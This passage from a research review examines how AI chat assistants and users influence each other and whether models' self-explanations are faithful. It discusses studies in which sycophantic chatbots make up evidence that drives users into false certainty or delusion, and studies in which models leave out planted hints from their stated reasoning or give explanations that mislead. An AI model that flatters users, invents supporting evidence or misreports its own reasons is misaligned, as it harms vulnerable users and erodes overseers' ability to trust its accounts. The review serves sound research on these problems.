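But people who pay close attention to the board may both think aloud more and play better later, whatever the assistant writes. To check for this, Li and colleagues adjusted for the participants' first unaided move, their confidence in it and their own estimate of their skill, and the association hardly changed. However, these measures barely predicted results in the later puzzles in the group without an assistant. They are therefore poor measures of the relevant ability, and adjusting for them does little to rule out this explanation. Li and colleagues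 therefore treat their results as associations, not as effects of thinking aloud.

### When a simulated user can stand in for a person

With simulated users, researchers can run far more conversations than they could with people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, each six turns long as the paper counts them. They defined 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour, such as whether the assistant guides a student towards a solution or does the task for them. According to a language model that judged the conversations, the models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1 per cent. In the cases that experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3 per cent of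 the time.

Despite its name, ImpactBench scores what the assistant writes, not its effect on a person, so the simulated user only has to create realistic situations in which the assistant can behave well or badly. Testing whether the assistant makes people more dependent or less willing to think for themselves would also require a simulated user that changes as a real one would.

Tennenholtz and colleagues express this requirement as

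P_sim(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z) = P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁, z),

where uₜ is the user's next message, hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and z is the description that steers the simulator. The equation has to hold for conversations with the assistant we want to test, including ones that don't resemble the recorded chats. As their example of the "easily frustrated" user showed, it fails when z comes from a complete chat and so partly describes the old assistant.

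One of their solutions is to fix the user's initial state and a rule for how that state changes before the conversation starts. For the flat conversation, we could simulate a user who is anxious about the deadline, believes confident statements and becomes cautious when asked about the lease. Whether this user books movers would then depend on what the assistant writes. However, we can't guarantee that the event we want to study will happen. For example, if we want to see how an assistant calms a frustrated user, a good assistant may never frustrate the user.

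These conditions remove a bias in how researchers steer the simulation, but they don't make a language model react like a person. Researchers can only check whether it does by comparing it with real people. Even a perfect simulator would only represent people who fit a certain description. It could support the claim that anxious, trusting users would book less often if the assistant asked about the lease, but it couldn't establish that this user would have waited.

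### Evidence that simulated users behave differently

Li and colleagues also tried to enlarge their study with simulated participants. They gave several language models a range of personas and 14 real messages as examples, then had the models work on the same puzzles with the same kind of assistant. The examples raised the similarity between simulated and real writing styles from 0.88 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. The simulations produced 270 conversations with 1,347 participant messages.

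The simulated participants reproduced some of the human patterns, such as the assistant being much more likely to give the best move when they asked directly for a solution. But thinking aloud was associated with lower odds of the assistant giving the best move with real participants (0.44 times) and higher odds with simulated ones (2.22 times). Li and colleagues therefore did not use the simulated conversations as evidence about how participants influence the assistant.

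They suggest that the simulated participants more often named specific squares and combined several kinds of request in one message. This explanation fits another of their results. When real participants thought aloud by naming a square and asking whether it was a good move, as in "I'm considering G2. Does this work?", the assistant gave them the best move much more often than it did after other kinds of thinking aloud. Part of the discrepancy may also come from the calculation, because the human figures account for other requests in the same message and the simulated ones apparently don't. Whatever the cause, a close match in style was not enough to show that the simulated conversations would work like the real ones.

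### Editing what real users wrote

To test cause and effect, Li and colleagues went back to the messages people had sent. They had a language model change one feature of a message, kept the board, the earlier conversation and the assistant the same, and compared the assistant's replies to the two versions. For example, the model changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?"

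In 149 pairs of this kind, the assistant gave the best move in 46 per cent of its replies to the original message and 94 per cent of its replies to the edited one. The reverse edit, in 132 pairs, lowered the share from 94 to 74 per cent. Changing a question about the next move into one about the previous move raised the share of replies that described the board from 16 to 94 per cent, though in only 32 pairs. In larger sets of pairs, the net changes for the three edits were 42, 22 and 65 percentage points respectively. The first and third kinds of edit also changed the replies of three other assistant models in the same direction, by 18 to 82 points.

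These results show that the way a participant asks can change the assistant's next reply. The participant's general attentiveness can't explain the difference, since both versions come from the same point in the same conversation. But the experiment doesn't show how well the participant would have played later, so Li and colleagues don't extend their causal claim to later play.

The experiment also leaves out thinking aloud, the behaviour most strongly linked to later performance. And some edits change more than the form of a question. "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?", which asks about the last move, so we would expect a different answer. The a7 example is a cleaner test because both versions ask for advice about the next move.

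Editing a user's message helps explain how the person influences the model. Measuring how the model influences the person requires changing what the assistant writes and letting someone respond.

### When belief and agreement strengthen each other

In conversations that seem to draw people into delusions, it matters how the user and the chatbot affect each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user's belief and a chatbot's agreement can reinforce each other. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes surer and expresses it more strongly, which adds the stronger version to the chatbot's input. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) suggests that this process can start with ideas that seem harmless to both sides.

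A simpler explanation is that the chatbot merely echoes the user, whose beliefs would have developed in much the same way without it. Radio and television have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. A transcript in which both sides become more extreme fits either explanation.

Dohnány and colleagues tested their proposal in about 300 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. They varied how paranoid the simulated user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is useful evidence about how GPT-4o-mini responds to a paranoid user, but weak evidence about people because the same model wrote the user's reactions. They acknowledge this limit.

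Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a user who reasons perfectly could also fall into such a loop. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. In the mathematical model, the user initially thinks a certain statement is as likely to be true as false. Each round then has four steps:

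1. The user expresses an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make it up.
4. The user updates their belief according to the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

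Each report for the false answer multiplies the user's odds for it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A user who starts at even odds is more than 99 per cent sure of it once the reports for it outnumber those against it by 12. A sycophantic chatbot can produce this imbalance because each report makes the user more likely to express the same opinion again, which the chatbot then supports.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer at some point. Even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that gave random answers, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every level. The difference shows the effect of feedback between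 the user and the chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements, or warning the user that it might be sycophantic, made false certainty less common but didn't eliminate it.

The simulations show that mutual reinforcement doesn't require a user who reasons badly, but they aren't evidence that it has happened to anybody, because Chandra and colleagues built the influence in both directions into the model. Unlike real people, who can ask a friend, their simulated user has no other source of information, and it never ends the conversation early.

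### Who influenced whom in real chats

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for influence in both directions between user and chatbot in 390,447 messages from 19 people. These seem to be the same logs that Moore and colleagues coded, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. A language model labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

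Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much earlier delusional messages helped predict later ones. For a user's message, their equation has the form

log-odds of a delusion = α + β_C z_C + β_U z_U,

where α is that user's baseline and z_C and z_U are the accumulated influence of the chatbot's and the user's own earlier delusional messages. A second equation does the same for the chatbot. The influence of a single message fades with each further turn of the speaker it affects, so that after t turns it is β × e^(−λt), with a separate β and λ for each of the four paths. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

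The first two columns of numbers below follow from the study's average estimates. The last is the average accumulated influence over the actual conversations.

| Path | One message, after 1 turn | One message, after 3 turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
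| Chatbot to own later messages | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

On these estimates, users influence the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot influences them less at first but for somewhat longer. The largest accumulated influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to trigger sudden increases in delusional content and chatbots sustain it.

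Mehta and colleagues also compared their equations with a version that left out the path from chatbot to user, and the full version predicted the messages significantly better. This counts against the idea that the chatbot only echoes the user. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a modest dependence would be statistically significant, and the test doesn't identify its cause. They describe dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for a causal effect.

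A change of topic could produce much of the same pattern. If a user moves from spreadsheets to a theory about faster-than-light travel, delusional messages may be more common on both sides until the topic changes again. The equations include a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation, so their estimates of influence may include the persistence of a topic. The labels could add to the problem, because the language model was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. A delusional message may therefore have made it more likely to label an ambiguous reply as delusional too.

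We could test the two paths that end in the chatbot by replaying one of these logs. We would replace the chatbot's earlier endorsements with neutral replies, keep the user's messages, and see whether the model still endorses the delusion. Another experiment gives some reason to expect an effect, since models corrected a false claim less often when it appeared as their own earlier thought.

The two paths that end in the user are much harder to test, because nobody can rerun the person. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to study how delusions develop. A trial could still compare two safeguards, such as having the chatbot question an implausible claim and having it suggest that the user discuss the claim with someone they trust. The difference between the groups would show how the chatbot's replies affect what people later believe, without giving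 anyone replies designed to harm them.

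## Explanations written by language models

The user in the flat conversation can get an explanation without attribution scores or replays. They can ask "Why 31 July?", or paste the chat into another model and ask how the date got into the letter. Most people who want a conversation explained will probably do one of these, because both take little time or effort and give answers in ordinary language. But language models write fluently whether or not their explanations are faithful, so we need a way to check them.

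### Asking the model about its own reply

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own output is an output like any other. The model writes the explanation as it wrote the original output, by predicting one token after another, so producing it is "simply another execution of the language model". An explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the parameters, training data or activations behind the original output. If the model can't draw on this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

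This argument shows that we can't simply trust a self-explanation, but its conclusion depends on the assumption in its "if" clause. When the model processes the transcript to answer the user's question, it computes activations for every token of A1 again. If the model and the preceding text are the same, these activations are practically the same as when it wrote A1, and it can use them through attention. The model therefore has access to some information about the earlier computation, but only experiments can show whether it uses that information.

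Asking for an explanation during a conversation changes the conversation being explained. Suppose an assistant has claimed, without support, that notice counts from the first of the month, and it repeats this rule when the user asks "Why 31 July?" The transcript now contains the rule twice, and the assistant bases every later reply on that transcript. An unfaithful explanation can therefore strengthen the original mistake. To avoid this, we can ask the question in a copy of the conversation, much as *BayesBench* leaves its test questions out of the history.

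The model may also have less information than when it wrote the reply. With older Claude models, the interface removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so a model that chose the rule in its reasoning would later have to guess why. The model that answers "Why did you write that?" may not even be the one that wrote A1, since a router may have switched models or a developer may have typed A1 by hand.

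Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Their question was about the cases, not about how ChatGPT had produced them, but the example shows that asking the same model a follow-up question is not an independent check.

Sarkar still sees a use for these texts. People mostly want an explanation to help them decide whether to rely on an output. If the assistant said that it had assumed a rule and told the user to check the lease, the answer would help even if it didn't reflect how the model had arrived at the date.

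### Testing whether an explanation predicts other answers

We can test a self-explanation without knowing the model's true reasons. If the explanation is right, it should help somebody predict how the model will answer related questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to measure it for explanations in free text. (This is not the Chen group that wrote *KnowMT-Bench*.)

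In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. To test this systematically, language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The main measure is

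precision = (1/|C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where C\* is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the answer people infer for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

On yes/no questions that required several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's precision was 81 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 84 per cent when it explained the answer afterwards. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.01). The main weakness of this design is that it didn't test people who saw only the question and the answer. They might have predicted many of the related answers too.

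Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that comparison. They have other language models predict each answer once without the explanation and once with it, and compute

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Most of the questions come from real datasets. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether they have heart disease, and the related question changes at most two details of the description.

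Explanations from all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, helped the predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. But depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to have the car swerve into the men.

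To find out how much of the gain comes from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those of other models, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit comes from reasons that another model could also have given. Part of the remaining difference may come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, which may be gone in a later turn. However, the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text, also had an advantage of 1.7 points.

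These predictors were language models, and people seem to benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

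### Asking within the same conversation

None of these studies involves asking the model about a reply in the middle of a chat. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Would this change your answer?* because they ask their question in a new user turn after the model's reply. They first collected unexpected replies, mostly to real user requests, and had a language model investigate each one by editing the prompt and sampling new replies.

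In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it. We can then ask the model whether this renaming would change its answer, already knowing that it does.

They also tested the models on planted hints, such as a user adding "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole" to a question about someone's behaviour. They asked the models whether removing the hint would have changed their reply. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B answered yes at least 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no, and it identified none of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its reply. Asking either model about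 a single reply would therefore have produced a clear answer with almost no information about whether the hint had changed that reply.

Qwen3-8B improved after training on the results of prompt edits, recognising 82 per cent of the cases in which the user's opinion had mattered and wrongly reporting an influence in 9 per cent of the others. But the improvement doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. An earlier study with the same two models had found that self-prediction was more accurate, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ.

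They also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which would be more useful to a person in a chat. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific claims about what would change the reply, many of which were wrong.

### Stated reasoning and reports about internal states

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, so it looks like better evidence, but it can still leave out something that influenced the answer. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that used a hint planted in the prompt acknowledged it in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

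Planted hints are convenient because researchers know what to look for, but results with them may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method meant to make stated reasoning more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 points in tests with hints but only 2 on more general questions. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to test. In their own experiment, reasoning texts used in place of explanations also helped predict related answers.

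*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests directly whether a model can report on its activations, by adding the direction for some concept to them and asking the model whether it notices anything. Models sometimes answer correctly, but the paper leaves open how far this applies under more natural conditions.

A model can also answer correctly for other reasons. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that the model not just infer the change from its own odd output, as a person might infer from their slurred speech that they are drunk. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses the possibility that the model detects only that something is unusual, because its altered activations don't fit the text in its context.

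*Latent Introspection* (2026) is the most relevant of these studies to conversations. It adds the concept while the model processes the first turn and removes it before the second, when the model answers questions about it. The text of the first turn is the same with or without the concept, so neither the model nor a reader could detect the concept from that text. Under some prompts, the model's answers still contained information about whether a concept had been added and which one.

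This counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's argument, since information from an earlier turn's activations reached a later report without appearing in the text. But reporting an artificially added concept is much easier than explaining a reply. A model might be able to report that it was representing deadlines while it wrote A1, but not to explain why it assumed a rule instead of asking about the lease.

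### A second model that reads the whole transcript

A second model can describe the conversation without adding a turn to it. It can also cover all the turns at once, whereas a question like "Why 31 July?" concerns a single reply. It doesn't have access to the first model's activations, but self-explanations have only a small advantage, which suggests that this matters little.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VISTA, a tool for researchers who study how models reason over several turns. A language model reads a session and draws a tree showing which reasoning steps depend on which earlier ones. The researcher can then edit any message and continue from there, in the same session or a parallel one, with the same model or another.

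The evidence for VISTA is one worked example, a puzzle in which a model has to find a secret code by testing guesses against a set of rules called verifiers. The model ignored the result from one verifier and drew a conclusion that contradicted it. VISTA showed the omission, and the researcher could edit the history and run the puzzle again. Zhang and colleagues write that if the mistake is corrected in the new session, this confirms the cause, but a single run can't confirm it without reruns of the unedited session for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often VISTA's trees are accurate or whether they help researchers find errors faster.

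The tree and the replay still work well together. Like a provenance graph, the tree suggests which message to edit, and the replay tests that suggestion, so an inaccurate tree does less harm.

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is for the person having the conversation. After each message, GPT-4o lists the user's goals, merges them with earlier ones, and judges whether the chat model's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal. It also gives a reason for each judgement and quotes the reply as evidence. In the conversation about the flat, it might list "find out when I can leave" and "write to my landlord" and mark both as confirmed. The unsupported rule would probably not appear, because the user never stated avoiding it as a goal.

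In a study with 20 participants, half used OnGoal and half used a plain version without the judgements. They had 15 minutes to produce an article that satisfied two bosses with partly conflicting wishes, such as formal and informal language. Participants with OnGoal found reviewing the chat less effort (2.0 against 3.2 on a five-point scale). They spent less time reading but more time evaluating and reviewing, and the average times for all three activities add up to 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without. Coscia and colleagues' claim that participants with OnGoal spent less time is therefore true only of reading. According to GPT-4o's own evaluations, the replies satisfied about as many of the six goals in both groups (3.7 and 3.8).

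The study of OnGoal didn't compare the system's judgements with those of experts. Participants rated the accuracy of the judgements at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the list of goals. After reading the system's evidence, one participant changed their mind about whether a goal had been met. The evidence may have led them to notice something they had overlooked, or it may have led them to abandon a correct opinion. We would need an independent judgement to know which.

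Some participants also took the highlighted passages as a sign of where the chat model was focusing its attention, but OnGoal has no information about that. The reasons it gives are about whether a reply meets a goal, so they can show that the model ignored a request but not why.

Giving the second model access to activations doesn't automatically solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits, with and without tools that describe a model's activations in words or as features. None of the three tools improved its predictions. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had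 chosen xqc because he is one. Opus had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript, because the name appeared nowhere in the prompt except in that default setting.

### Choosing a test that fits the claim

Suppose a second model explains the flat conversation this way: "The assistant assumed a rule about notice, the user relied on the resulting date, and the letter therefore gives 31 July." The text alone shows that no earlier turn contains the rule, that the date first appears in A1 and that U2 repeats it. It doesn't show that the user relied on the date, since they may have planned to move that day anyway. Nor does it establish the "therefore", which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The table gives a suitable test for three kinds of claim.

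| Claim | Test | What remains open if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| No turn before A1 supports the rule | Agreement with people who read the transcript independently | Whether the rule affected the letter |
| The letter would give a different date if A1 had asked about the lease | Prediction of a replay that nobody has run yet | How the model produced the date |
| The account helps the user notice the assumption | A trial that counts how many users check the lease with and without the account | Whether the rest of the account is true |

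Agreement with human coders is only useful if the coders work without seeing the model's explanation. The people who checked MTCABench's model-written gold graphs saw each finished graph, which makes it easier to overlook what is missing. Even independent coders can agree with a model on something false, because they read the same text and may find the same explanation plausible.

Before we can test an account's predictions, we have to specify whether the user's later messages stay fixed in the replay. One example is the claim that the letter gives 31 July because of A1. Karvonen and colleagues count such a claim as true if the edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes it by at most 15. In the flat conversation, neutralising A1 had an effect of 10 points when the later messages stayed fixed (the direct effect) and 65 points when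 they could change (the total effect), so the claim is false in the first replay and true in the second.

The test should also include edits that turn out to make no difference. Otherwise, a model that answers yes to everything, as Qwen3-8B did, would get a perfect score. And we should compare the predictions with those of someone who has only the transcript, since an account that only repeats what is obvious from the transcript would also lead to correct predictions for many replays.

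An explanation's usefulness should be measured separately from its accuracy, because readers can get nothing from an accurate explanation or feel helped by an inaccurate one. Asking readers how confident they are isn't enough, since participants in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident while their predictions hardly improved. For the user with the flat, a better measure is whether they check the lease before paying the movers.
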